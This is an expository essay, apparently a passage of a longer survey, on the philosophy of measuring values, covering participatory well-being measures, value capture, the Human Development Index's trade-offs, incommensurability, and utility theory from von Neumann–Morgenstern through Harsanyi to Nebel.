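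Rodriguez Duque and colleagues imagine a team that wants to measure depression with a brain scanner. To match patterns of brain activity to levels of depression, the team must first decide whether more depression means more symptoms, worse symptoms or greater disruption to a person's life. Consider a girl with seven mild symptoms who still goes to school, and a boy with three who cannot leave his room. The girl scores higher if the team counts symptoms, but the boy scores higher if it measures disruption. If a clinic gives its next appointment to the patient with the higher score, the definition determines who gets help. Physicists also have more than one way to define temperature, but their choice doesn't help or harm anyone in this way.

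Rodriguez Duque and colleagues conclude that when a questionnaire conflicts with its users' values, they may reject its results as measurements, not just as unhelpful. This seems to go too far. The team needs values to decide which kind of depression to measure, but whether the scanner detects that kind is a question of fact. A scanner that counts symptoms accurately does measure the number of symptoms, even in a clinic that should be measuring disruption. Rodriguez Duque and colleagues would answer that a measure is valid only for a purpose, and that the purpose includes the good it is meant to do. But the clinic's staff still need to know whether the scanner is faulty or they have chosen the wrong thing to measure, because the remedies are different.

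Their practical proposal does not depend on this point. They recommend a repeated cycle, which they call ethical iterations:

1. Identify the values behind the present definition and measure.
2. Collect evidence about the effects of using them.
3. Find out what the people affected care about.
4. Revise the values in light of the evidence and of general ethical principles.
5. Change the definition, the measure or the way people use it.

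Foundry might end up replacing the PHQ-9, or it might keep it and have staff discuss the answers with each young person.

### Participants can be wrong

People who have adapted to hardship may judge their own lives too favourably. One Turn2us participant said she would have called herself satisfied when she was living with an abusive husband. Participants gave this as a reason to distrust life satisfaction scores, but people can make the same kind of mistake when they help define a measure. A woman in the project said her earlier idea of thriving, which included being married, had come from society.

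Alexandrova and Fabian reply that co-production lets academics, staff and participants challenge one another, so researchers need not accept whatever participants say. The interviews give them time to do this. The reply is reasonable if someone involved has recognized the mistake, as these participants had, but weaker if everyone shares it. Rodriguez Duque and colleagues assume that people's values can eventually be reconciled with one another and with general ethical principles, and leave mistaken values and lasting conflicts for later work.

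Giving participants more say could also make a measure technically worse. In health research, patients often help to write the items, but specialists then run the statistical tests and may drop an item patients consider crucial. Alexandrova and Fabian would let patients contest that decision, and accept that the resulting scale may be a compromise. Keeping the item could well be right if it covers something no other item does. But patients also lose out if a less reliable scale fails to detect that a treatment is working.

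### Local measures and national comparisons

A scale made for Turn2us clients could not show whether they are thriving more than hospice patients, whose scale came from a different group. A government dividing its money between debt advice and hospices may want this comparison. Alexandrova and Fabian concede that co-production may not suit national statistics, for which governments usually consult the public more broadly.

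Local measures can partly overlap. Health, income, relationships and autonomy come up in many participatory projects, so researchers could use standard questions for these and local ones for the rest. Turn2us' *Our Model of Thriving* also describes the charity's plan to work with other charities on a more general version of its model. That version would allow more comparisons, but it would probably lose some of the detail that made the original useful to Turn2us.

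### Choosing the participants

Alexandrova and Fabian count anyone who could foreseeably gain or lose from the research as a stakeholder. This includes service users and other members of the public, officials and service providers, and the researchers. The definition excludes hardly anyone, and it leaves open how much influence each group should have. For example, donors to Turn2us have an interest in how the charity measures success, but it isn't obvious that they should help define thriving for its clients.

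The charity's co-production lead recruited participants from a list of people who had expressed interest. Participants needed free time, a willingness to work through difficult ideas and a cooperative temperament. Because of the terms of the charity's original endowment, most came from professions or skilled trades. Someone with two jobs and no childcare would have found it hard to take part, and might have had a different idea of thriving. The surveys brought in more people but gave them less influence than the working group had. Whoever selects the participants is therefore already making a value judgement. Alexandrova and Fabian also warn that participation can become a box-ticking exercise or a form of publicity, and know of no simple remedy.

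### Agreement and truth

A moral realist, who thinks that some value judgements are true whatever anyone believes, will object that agreement cannot make a life good. If everyone in the working group had agreed that thriving does not require friends, they could all have been wrong. Alexandrova and Fabian can accept this, because they defend participation as a source of legitimacy. A fair trial can convict an innocent person, but we still have good reason to prefer it to a judge who decides alone. According to Hear This Idea, Alexandrova also denies that well-being is relative to individual taste, and believes that people can have expertise about values.

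*A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* argues that defining well-being requires philosophical theories. Participants can use these theories, as they did in the Turn2us project, but someone still has to explain why housing or purpose is good for people, and the group's agreement doesn't explain that.

The realist also has a reason to consult participants, because they can provide evidence about what a value means even if they don't get to decide it. In a later paper on value judgements in science, Anderson argues that emotional experiences can count as evidence for a value judgement. The woman who had thought that thriving included being married changed her mind after she left her marriage and found that she was happier and more independent. Her experience is evidence that her old idea of thriving was wrong, though it doesn't prove that her new one is correct, even for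 her. Researchers who had only asked her to rate her satisfaction would have missed this evidence.

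## The view that scoring changes or loses what matters

A longer questionnaire might have recorded what the woman in the Turn2us project learned by leaving her marriage. Some critics doubt that better questions are enough, because they object to scoring itself. They have three complaints, which people often run together:

- To make sense to people far away, a score has to leave out the circumstances that gave the value its meaning.
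- Combining unlike values in one score fixes a rate at which more of one makes up for less of another.
- People who live with a score may start to care about it instead of what they cared about before.

### Hides and acres

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) illustrates the first complaint with an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile river valley than on poor soil. A king who gave each soldier a hide gave them all a similar living, whereas giving each of them ten acres would leave some well off and others hungry. But only local people knew the soil, the weather and the movements of game well enough to say how much land made a hide, so distant officials could not administer the system. An acre is the same size everywhere, so officials can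 record acres and add them up, but the total does not show how many families the land could support.

Porter thinks the same trade-off occurs whenever people turn knowledge into numbers. People who have little in common can share a number because somebody has already removed whatever takes local knowledge to understand. Nguyen sees this in school grades. A teacher can write different comments for a future nurse and a future lawyer. A grade cannot be adapted this way, but an admissions officer can average grades, sort thousands of applicants by them and set a cut-off. According to the historians Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, whom Nguyen cites, early American grading differed from school to school and was meant to encourage learning, but administrators and employers pushed for grades they could read at a glance.

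Better measurement can recover some of what goes missing. Porter mentions older Polish units of land that varied with the quality of the soil, and a school could grade clarity and originality separately. But each new measure has to mean the same thing in every village or school, so facts that matter in only one of them will still be left out. These omissions also affect later uses of the data. The University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen's New Book 'The Score'* (2026) gives the example of software that colleges use to predict which students will succeed. If its designers define success as graduating, the software cannot measure whether students become more curious.

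Losing context is sometimes harmless. A farmer buying grass seed needs to know only how many acres he has. But if a king is paying his soldiers in land, the quality of the soil also matters, so acres are the wrong unit.

### A common metric

The second complaint is that scoring turns differences of kind into differences of amount, which would be true even if no context were lost. In 1998 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens defined commensuration as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. They regard it as a use of power as well as a technique, because whoever chooses the metric makes that change. Suppose a government plans a dam that would flood a village graveyard. Villagers who say that no sum could compensate them are refusing to have the graveyard counted as one more cost.

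*What's New with Numbers* (Mennicken and Espeland, 2019) adds that people often combine measures into indices and rankings, which then circulate far from the people who made them. These figures look precise even when they are not. Their users may not know that someone had to decide how much each measure should count relative to the others.

### What a year of life is worth in the Human Development Index

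The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person. Years and dollars are proper quantities, so they avoid the problem with averaging ordinal answers, but the UNDP still has to choose how to combine them.

It first puts each component on a scale from 0 to 1, using a fixed minimum and maximum. For life expectancy L, the score is

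I_L = (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min).

The income score, I_Y, works in the same way but uses the logarithm of income, so that an extra dollar counts for more in a poor country. With I_S for schooling, the index was originally the arithmetic mean of the three scores:

H = (I_L + I_S + I_Y) / 3.

In 2010 the UNDP changed to the geometric mean:

H = (I_L × I_S × I_Y)^(1/3).

A country that scores 0.7 on all three dimensions and one that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have the same arithmetic mean, 0.7, because the second country's strengths fully make up for its weakness. The second country's geometric mean is lower, at 0.62. The UNDP wanted the Human Development Index (HDI) to reflect how well rounded a country's performance is. Francisco Rodríguez defended the change to the geometric mean in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010), a blog post for New York University's Development Research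 Institute, arguing that the less a country has of something, the more it should gain from an improvement.

The economist Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, worked out how much extra income per person would make up for one year less of life expectancy and leave the index unchanged. For small changes, the two formulas give these amounts, where Y is income per person:

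- Arithmetic mean: Y × ln(Y_max / Y_min) / (L_max − L_min)
- Geometric mean: Y × ln(Y / Y_min) / (L − L_min)

A year of life is worth about a tenth of average income in every country under the first formula. That was about $18 in Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, with an average income of $176. Ravallion found that under the second formula, a year was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The UNDP would therefore have recorded an improvement in human development if Zimbabwe had adopted a policy that raised annual income by 52 cents a person and shortened the average life by a year.

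The figure is so low because Zimbabwe's income was barely above the minimum of $163, which made its income score almost zero. An extra 50 cents raised that score by nearly 4%. Zimbabwe's life expectancy of 47 was 27 years above the minimum of 20, so losing one of those years lowered the life expectancy score by nearly 4% as well. Because the scores are multiplied, the two changes cancel out.

Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, reports another of Ravallion's calculations. With income and schooling unchanged, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to match the next lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anand also examines the UNDP's claim that every change affects the geometric mean. If a country scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0, raising the first score to 0.8 leaves its geometric mean at 0 but raises its arithmetic mean from 0.3 to 0.4.

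Rodríguez had replied to such criticism that the money value of a year of life is irrelevant to the index and that even calculating it is incorrect. Ravallion (2010) answers in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that Rodríguez could not consistently say this and also criticise the old index for letting one component fully replace another, since that too is a complaint about trade-offs. Ravallion is right. Anyone who used the index to judge a policy accepted, without knowing it, that a year of a Zimbabwean's life was worth 51 cents, though presumably nobody at the UNDP believed this.

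Both critics would keep an index but change its formula. Anand would return to the arithmetic mean, because then an extra year of life adds the same amount to the index in every country, however rich or educated its people are. Ravallion prefers an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, in which gains count for less as a country does better on a component, but the value of a year of life does not depend on income. Better measurement can therefore answer this part of the complaint, or at least make the rates public so that people can argue about them.

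### When no rate seems right

Other critics believe that for some values there is no correct rate to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career, perhaps with a little more pay, would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

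A careers adviser who scores the options out of 100 cannot represent this judgement. If she gives both careers 80, the improved legal career gets 81 and ranks above music. If she gives them different scores, one already ranks above the other before the improvement. No choice of weights avoids this, because any two scores are either equal or unequal.

Philosophers explain such cases in several ways. One explanation is that the person doesn't know enough about the two careers, so more information could in principle settle the matter. Another is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting the hairs doesn't settle the question. Ruth Chang argues instead that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Imagine a line of sculptors, each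 slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Chang thinks that one small step along the line could not suddenly make a comparison with Mozart impossible. Since Mozart can be compared with the last sculptor, he can also be compared with Michelangelo.

If Chang is right, or if "better" is vague, a single score can still rank options correctly when they differ greatly. The adviser can rank a successful legal career above a failing musical one, but she would be wrong to treat a score of 81 against 80 as a reason to choose law. It would be more honest to describe the careers separately and rank only the clear cases.

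Raz also has a more radical argument. A man who is offered a large sum to leave his wife for a month may be indignant at the offer itself, not at its size. Raz claims that people can have certain relationships only if they regard companionship and money as impossible to exchange, which is different from thinking companionship is worth more. Someone who is willing to name a price may have a good life, but he cannot have companionship of that kind. If Raz is right, even careful scoring of the marriage against the money would misrepresent the marriage. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on whether people take part in a social convention such as marriage. She also points out, against a related argument by Elizabeth Anderson, that people sometimes have to compare goods they would rather not compare.

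### How people adopt a score

Nguyen begins his paper with John and Shelley, who went on a long European holiday with a relative of his. They wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, and would not go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps. They also cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goals. Only their steps came with a clear number, and Nguyen guesses that they never decided that walking mattered more than art or friendship.

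He calls this value capture, and it has three conditions. A person or group has rich and subtle values, or is still forming them. They encounter a simplified version of those values, often a number, in their surroundings. That version then comes to dominate their decisions, and they do not adapt it to themselves.

Many uses of metrics fall outside this definition. A woman may follow her step count for three months, ask herself whether she feels any better, and drop it if she doesn't. A student who wants to work on immigration reform may consult law school rankings but choose a lower-ranked school that teaches activism. Both are still deciding by their own values. But people can be captured without changing how they describe their values. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth but judge every article she writes by its citations. Nguyen says something similar happened to him,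 in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*. He took up philosophy because he loved questions about the meaning of life, became obsessed with journal and department rankings, and ended up writing philosophy that bored him.

### Value capture and Goodhart's law

Value capture differs from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its link to its target once people aim at the measure. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. Suppose an employer offers a prize for walking, and a woman wins it by fastening her step counter to her dog. Her count no longer shows how far she walks, as Goodhart's law predicts, but she may not care about steps at all. John and Shelley did walk, so their counts stayed accurate, but their priorities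 changed.

Rankings can change what people value and leave out what matters. Nguyen draws on a study of American law schools by Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank the schools, applicants read about their missions, visited them and thought about what they wanted from a legal career. Some schools concentrated on research, others on corporate law or on serving poor communities. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants relied on them. Schools that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants, so most gave up their missions.

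Nguyen thinks the deans may have kept their old values and only responded to bad incentives. He argues that many students went further and assumed the highest-ranked school was the best. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from what applicants wrote online. Employers care about rankings too, so a student who equated rank with quality and one who only wanted a good job might write much the same things. Nguyen also cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who found that governments became eager to rise in the Human Development Index even though a higher rank brought no concrete reward. They largely ignored the long accompanying report, which warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Incentives explain less here, though a government may still want the prestige.

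### Why capture might be bad

Everyone learns values from parents, friends and teachers, so it is not enough to object that captured people get theirs from outside. They also sometimes have a choice, as when people buy Fitbits because they want the extra motivation. Nguyen is undecided about whether capture violates autonomy, and bases his case on a more practical argument.

He borrows its main premise from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks that people improve their values by trying them out. They live with a goal for a while, notice whether they feel engaged or bored, and adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs he could do with control, and came home from trips happy and rested. Someone who adopts a metric unchanged skips this adjustment. She cannot change how a Fitbit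 counts or how a magazine ranks law schools, and an institution needs its metric to be the same for everyone.

A more accurate score would not answer this argument, and might even make capture more likely, because people would have better reason to trust it. Nguyen adds that numbers are attractive whether or not they are accurate, because they are easy to understand and make decisions easy to justify to others. They also offer some of the pleasure of a game, in which players always know what they are trying to do, although players can drop a game's goal when they finish.

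The argument is weak where it relies on feelings as feedback. The Turn2us participant who would have called herself satisfied while living with an abusive husband might have done better with an outside standard. Capture can also do more good than harm, as Nguyen accepts. A man who would never exercise without a step count may be better off obsessed with steps than sitting at home. Adopting public scores has a real downside, but the argument does not show how often it outweighs the benefits.

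Values can still be left out when people help define the measure. Nguyen gives a slightly fictionalised account of a campaign he joined to defend the humanities at his university. The group set targets of 5% more humanities posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of color among the faculty. He also wanted to push for creativity in new appointments, but the group had no way to track it over several years as its members changed. Nguyen calls this value swamping. The members chose the targets themselves, but they could choose only targets that everyone could follow.

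### The case for scoring

When Cicero prosecuted the Roman governor Verres for corruption in 70 BC, he asked his audience to pay attention to tedious figures because they showed that Verres had made indecent profits from collecting taxes. Mennicken and Espeland, who tell the story, add that his calculations were suspect and that his listeners may not have been able to follow them. This partly supports Nguyen's worry that people trust numbers just because they are numbers. But an opponent could check Cicero's figures, unlike the bare claim that Verres was greedy.

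The Human Development Index shows the same advantage. Ravallion could calculate the 51-cent figure because the UNDP had published its formula. If a committee had ranked the countries in private, it might have given even less weight to Zimbabwean lives, and no outsider could have proved it. Measurement can also reveal unintended neglect. A health ministry may not know that people in one district die ten years earlier than people elsewhere until somebody calculates life expectancy for each district.

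Scores can restrain favouritism too. A housing officer who uses her own judgement can consider things that no form covers, but she can also give a flat to her cousin. If the council publishes a points system, a tenant who misses out can ask why someone with fewer points got the flat. Hides were also open to favouritism, since the local people who knew how much land a family needed could be generous to their friends.

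Defenders of scoring also point out that people trade values off even when they don't write down an exchange rate. A government that builds a road instead of a clinic has put shorter journeys ahead of better health. This does not prove that a correct rate exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better, so a person may reasonably pick either of two incommensurable options. But a series of such choices can leave people worse off. Suppose one department spends £20,000 for each year of life it saves, and another turns down projects that would save a year for £2,000. Moving £20,000 from the first to the second would lose one year of life and save ten. Officials are more likely to notice this if both departments publish their figures.

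These are good reasons for scoring decisions that affect many people and that outsiders are entitled to check, but they are much weaker for private life. Nguyen himself supports shared, precise targets for reducing carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates, where cooperation matters more than whether a target suits each person, but he sees little to gain from everyone adopting the same measure of fitness, music or family life. He proposes "value federalism", by analogy with countries that make some laws nationally and leave others to states or towns. People would pursue some values through large institutions with common metrics, and work out others in small groups or on their own. John and Shelley could send their step counts to a national health survey and still go to the opera.

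## Does a utility number say how good a life is?

People who avoid metrics in their private lives may still want governments to use them when a policy helps some citizens and harms others. Economists often compare such policies by utility. A utility number is backed by a representation theorem, whereas a life-satisfaction score depends on treating the steps between answers as equal. Utility therefore meets the demands of measurement theory better than most value scores do. If it still fails to show how good a life is, formal soundness is not enough to give a number ethical meaning.

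### Spacing from gambles

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to turn a ranking of preferences into a scale with meaningful spacing by asking about gambles. Suppose a woman would rather run a successful bakery than keep her present job, and would rather keep her job than run a bakery that fails. On a scale where success has a utility of 1 and failure has a utility of 0, her job has a utility of 0.7 if she is indifferent between keeping it and taking a 70% chance of success with a 30% chance of failure.

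The theorem gives the conditions under which such numbers work for all her gambles. Her preferences must be complete and transitive. Mixing two gambles with the same third one must not change which she prefers. No outcome may be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. If she meets these conditions, there is a utility function u such that she prefers gamble p to gamble q exactly when

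Σ p(x)u(x) > Σ q(x)u(x),

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x under p. Each sum is an expected utility. The only other functions that work in this way are au + b, with a > 0. Utility therefore has an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. On every version of the woman's scale, the step from failure to her job is 7/3 times the step from her job to success.

An adviser who treats these as steps in how good her life would be has to assume that she prefers what is better for her, and she may be wrong about the bakery. In *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, Baujard (2022) warns about a similar gap between the well-being that economists defend in theory and the quantity they measure in practice, such as willingness to pay. If the two differ, a policy can raise measured welfare while people's lives get worse.

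The adviser also has to assume that the spacing of her utilities matches the spacing of her well-being. Someone could doubt this even if she never made a mistake about which outcomes were better for her.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects of an act on everyone, but never explained why they should add rather than, say, give extra weight to the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi offered a reason in 1955. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his aggregation theorem in terms of what is better for people rather than what they prefer. It has three conditions:

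1. For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
2. The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall obeys them too.
3. A gamble that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking orders outcomes by

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ,

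and gambles by the expected value of W, where each uᵢ is a utility function for person i with a suitably chosen unit.

Under the third condition, the overall value of a gamble depends only on each person's expected utility. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for the two outcomes, so the overall value must also be halfway between the overall values of those outcomes. With other odds, both are averages weighted by the probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities, perhaps with a constant added, has this property, and the units of the uᵢ can be chosen so that every weight is 1.

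Harsanyi concluded that anyone who accepts the conditions should be a utilitarian. He reached a similar sum by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. Greaves accepts the correction that the theorem supports at most a weighted utilitarianism, because each person's utility has its own unit and so the theorem allows one person's well-being to count for more than another's. Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasise that neither of Harsanyi's theorems extends well to the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, which economists treat as standard and in which probabilities come from people's own beliefs.

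### Equal utility, unequal well-being

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities Harsanyi added up need not measure well-being. Suppose well-being has its own scale, and a man is indifferent between a well-being of 25 for certain and an even gamble between 0 and 100. The gamble offers 50 on average, so he would give up half of that to avoid the risk. His utility can't equal his well-being, but it can be the square root of his well-being. The certain outcome then has a utility of √25 = 5, and the gamble has an expected utility of (√0 + √100)/2 = 5.

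Now consider two people like him.

| Their well-being | Total utility | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 50 |
| 0 and 100 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 100 |

The two distributions are equally good by Harsanyi's sum, but a utilitarian who adds up well-being should strongly prefer the second. Adding square roots is a prioritarian method because a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If this example is possible, someone could accept all of Harsanyi's conditions and still reject utilitarianism.

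Harsanyi could answer that his utilities are the natural choice. But Weymark (2005) explains in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that he and Sen regard von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as ordinal, so any numbers that put the man's gambles in the right order will do. Squaring the man's expected utilities gives 25 for the certain outcome, 25 for the gamble and 100 for a well-being of 100, and still ranks all his gambles correctly. The number for a gamble is then no longer the average of the numbers for its outcomes. That property is convenient, but Sen and Weymark see no reason why a measure of well-being should have it.

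### Where does the 25 come from?

Harsanyi saw no point in Sen's refusal to call utility a measure of welfare, and described it as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen wrote an imaginary dialogue in which his own spokesman explained that his welfare numbers came from introspection.

Greaves suggests that Harsanyi may have been an operationalist about well-being, and that Sen thought people could grasp its scale by intuition alone. She rejects both positions. Operationalism would rule out even "mass" and "force", which have no separate measurement procedures that define them. Relying on intuition alone would let in meaningless terms. We should not believe a man who insists that he can tell by introspection whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", a word nobody has given a meaning.

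Greaves compares well-being to the size of cubic packages. Everyone agrees which of two cubes is bigger, but nobody can say whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide until they decide whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was like this before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better, but nothing in their use of the word settled exactly how much better. On this view, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning compatible with its earlier use, rather than confusing utility with well-being. He then proved that a form of utilitarianism, with well-being understood in that sense, follows from his conditions.

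On this view, anyone who uses the square-root example has to explain where the 25 comes from. Greaves considers three scales that do not depend on gambles, the first two of which assume that well-being is happiness:

- Count the distinct levels of happiness between two states.
- Use whatever physical quantity happiness turns out to depend on, such as how often certain neurons fire.
- Treat the value of a life as a sum of separate contributions from health, education, housing and so on, and recover the spacing from the order, as in conjoint measurement.

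Nobody knows whether the first two scales exist, and if they do, they need not match how much a change matters. For example, there could be many more levels between contentment and joy than between agony and discomfort. The third scale requires the parts of a life to contribute independently to how good it is, which Greaves finds implausible. Utility at least comes from judgements about which improvements are worth which risks.

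Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) try to restore the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism by adding formal assumptions. Greaves describes this approach as introducing a separate measure of well-being and requiring it to agree with utility. She replies that calling a new symbol "well-being" does not give it a meaning.

Greaves is right that critics cannot simply write down 25 and 100. But people compare improvements without thinking about gambles. Greaves herself treats it as a platitude that $100 does more for someone who can barely afford food than for someone who is comfortable. Suppose the man in the example says that going from the worst outcome to the middle one would improve his life far less than going from the middle one to the best, and that he turned down better gambles only because he hates uncertainty. We can understand him, even though his utilities make the two steps equal. An official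 who used those utilities would count his dislike of uncertainty as a fact about how good the outcomes are. Harsanyi may define "well-being" so that this is correct, but he then needs to give a reason to distribute benefits by that definition.

### A zero that will not stay put

Even if economists had a good scale of well-being, they would need a rule for ranking whole distributions, which they call a social welfare function. In a review essay, the philosopher Jacob Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, examines the rule that Matthew Adler favours in his book *Measuring Social Welfare*. An Atkinson function transforms each person's well-being, w, before adding up the results:

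g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

The number γ is positive, and a higher γ gives more priority to the worse off. When γ is 1, the formula is log w instead. When γ is ½, g(w) is twice the square root of w.

Adler assumes that well-being has a ratio scale, so one person can be twice as well off as another, but the unit is arbitrary. He infers that multiplying everyone's number by the same positive amount should never change a ranking. Among prioritarian rules, only Atkinson functions meet this requirement.

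The formula goes wrong when well-being is negative, meaning that a life has so much suffering that it is worse than not living. With γ at ½, the formula gives no real value, because it takes the square root of a negative number. With γ at 3, it gives a value, but a person at −10 contributes −0.005 to the total and a person at −1 contributes −0.5, so making miserable people more miserable raises the total.

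One response is to set the zero at the worst level that anyone would have under any available option. In Nebel's example, Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and a government can either help both by 1 unit or help only Bob by 3. Suppose a third option is added that would make both of them 100 units worse off. Even though nobody would choose it, it moves the zero down by 100.

| Option | Two options | Sum of square roots | Three options | Sum of square roots |
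|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help both | (1, 1) | 2.00 | (101, 101) | 20.10 |
| Help only Bob | (0, 3) | 1.73 | (100, 103) | 20.15 |
| Harm both | – | – | (0, 0) | 0 |

The government should help both people in the first case and only Bob in the second, although neither option's effects have changed. Square roots rise steeply near zero, so Ann's first unit counts for a lot in the first case. Around 100 they rise almost evenly, so Bob's larger gain counts for more. An official could favour Bob by adding a pointlessly cruel option to the agenda.

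Changing γ would not solve the problem. No continuous prioritarian rule can cover both positive and negative well-being if multiplying everyone's level by the same positive number never changes a ranking. Suppose four people are at zero, and a gain of 1 for one person exactly makes up for a loss of 0.8 for another. Then (1, −0.8, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). If we double everything, (2, −1.6, 0, 0) must also be as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). Sharing the gain and the loss more equally gives (1, −0.8, 1, −0.8), which a prioritarian must consider better than (2, −1.6, 0, 0), and therefore better than (0, 0, 0, 0). But (1, −0.8, 1, −0.8) is also the result of making the original exchange twice, with different pairs of people, so it can't be better than (0, 0, 0, 0).

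### Quantities with units

Nebel blames the requirement about multiplication. There are two ways to multiply everyone's number by ten. One is to switch from utils to a unit a tenth the size, the shmutil. Nobody's life changes, so the ranking should not change either. The other is to make everyone ten times better off, which might affect the ranking. Sen had noticed in 1977 that the usual framework represents both in the same way.

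Nebel's remedy is to apply ethical rules to quantities such as 2 utils, rather than to bare numbers such as 2. Physicists do the same when they write that force equals mass times acceleration, where "mass" stands for something like 5 kg. He illustrates the difference with trees that start at 1 metre and double in height every year. If Ann grows one tree for one year and another for two, their average height is 3 metres. Bob grows two trees for a year and nine months each, and his average is about 3.4 metres. If everyone waits twelve times as long, Ann's average becomes far greater than Bob's. Multiplying all the times has reversed the ranking, but nobody concludes that the year is the one true unit of time. The formula for height contains a fixed period, the year in which a tree doubles:

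h(t) = h(0) × 2^(t / 1 year).

In months, the fixed period becomes 12 months and the heights stay the same.

An ethical rule can contain a fixed amount of well-being in the same way. The Kolm–Pollak rule, which Adler rejects because multiplying everyone's well-being can change its rankings, adds up

g(w) = −e^(−w/λ),

where λ is an amount of well-being, such as 1 util. Changing from utils to shmutils multiplies both w and λ by ten, so w/λ stays the same. The rule also works for negative well-being. With λ at 1 util, helping both Ann and Bob scores −0.74 and helping only Bob scores −1.05. Moving the zero down by 100 utils divides both scores by the same huge number, so helping both still wins.

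A real change in well-being can alter the ranking. By this rule, a distribution with two people at 1 util each is slightly better than one with a person at 0.5 and a person at 2, but if everyone were half as well off, the unequal distribution would be better. Nebel thinks such reversals are at least reasonable. He recalls an agreement that ended a strike in France in 1968 by raising everyone's pay by the same percentage. Labourers on £80 a month got £10 more and executives on £800 got £100 more, and radicals complained that inequality had grown. People might reasonably think that raising everyone's well-being by the same percentage also increases inequality, and a fact about units cannot show that they are wrong.

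The drawback is an additional constant, λ, which nobody has an independent reason to believe in. Nebel compares it to the gravitational constant, which physicists accept because their best theory needs it. But he admits that no ethical rule is as well supported as a physical law.

### Doing without the numbers

*Utils and Shmutils* assumes that amounts of well-being can be added and divided like lengths. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, drops that assumption. He replaces each utility with what it is supposed to represent, the degree to which an outcome is good for a person, and then states which relations hold among these degrees. It may be possible only to order them, or also to compare their differences or ratios. Since there are no numbers to rescale, any transformation of the degrees is a real change in how well off people are.

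This allows some rules that economists thought required more information. If we can say who is better off than whom, but not by how much, then on the usual approach a few plausible axioms force us to give absolute priority either to the worst-off person affected or to the best-off. Nebel describes another rule, under which we choose a particular level of well-being, prefer the outcome in which more people are above it, and break ties in favour of the worst off. This requires only an ordering of levels of well-being. Similarly, a collector who wants only minerals above a certain hardness does not have to know how much harder one mineral is than another.

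Adding up well-being also requires a way to combine amounts of it. The economist Kenneth Arrow said he would like to be a utilitarian but asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?" People add lengths by laying rods end to end, and Nebel, in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, considers what the equivalent would be for well-being. One candidate is to join two episodes of pleasure or pain into a longer one. *Ethics without numbers* suggests imagining that a person lives one life and then another. One life would then be twice as good as a second if it were as good as living the second twice. Nebel considers it an open question whether well-being has this structure.

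### What would settle it

Sen and Weymark would have a much stronger case if someone found a scale of well-being that did not come from gambles and that matched how much changes matter in people's lives. If its spacing agreed with utility, Harsanyi's reading of his theorem would be right. If utilities were something like square roots of well-being, the theorem would support giving priority to the worse off. Without such a scale, Greaves's reply is hard to refute. Even so, the man who is indifferent between 25 for certain and an even gamble between 0 and 100 is weighing risks within his own life. We need a further ethical argument to conclude that leaving one person at 0 and another at 100 is as good as leaving both at 25.

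Adler and Nebel disagree about a different principle, which Nebel calls automorphism invariance. Under this principle, a transformation that preserves every relation among degrees of well-being, such as doubling them all on a ratio scale, must not change how outcomes rank. One argument for it is that we judge how well off people are only by comparison. We could not tell our own world from one in which everyone was twice as well off in every possible outcome, so perhaps there is no difference between them. Nebel replies that we also cannot tell the real world from a perfect illusion, yet we do not conclude that they are the same. He adds that we may be able to judge directly that one distribution is better than another, and infer people's levels of well-being from those judgements.

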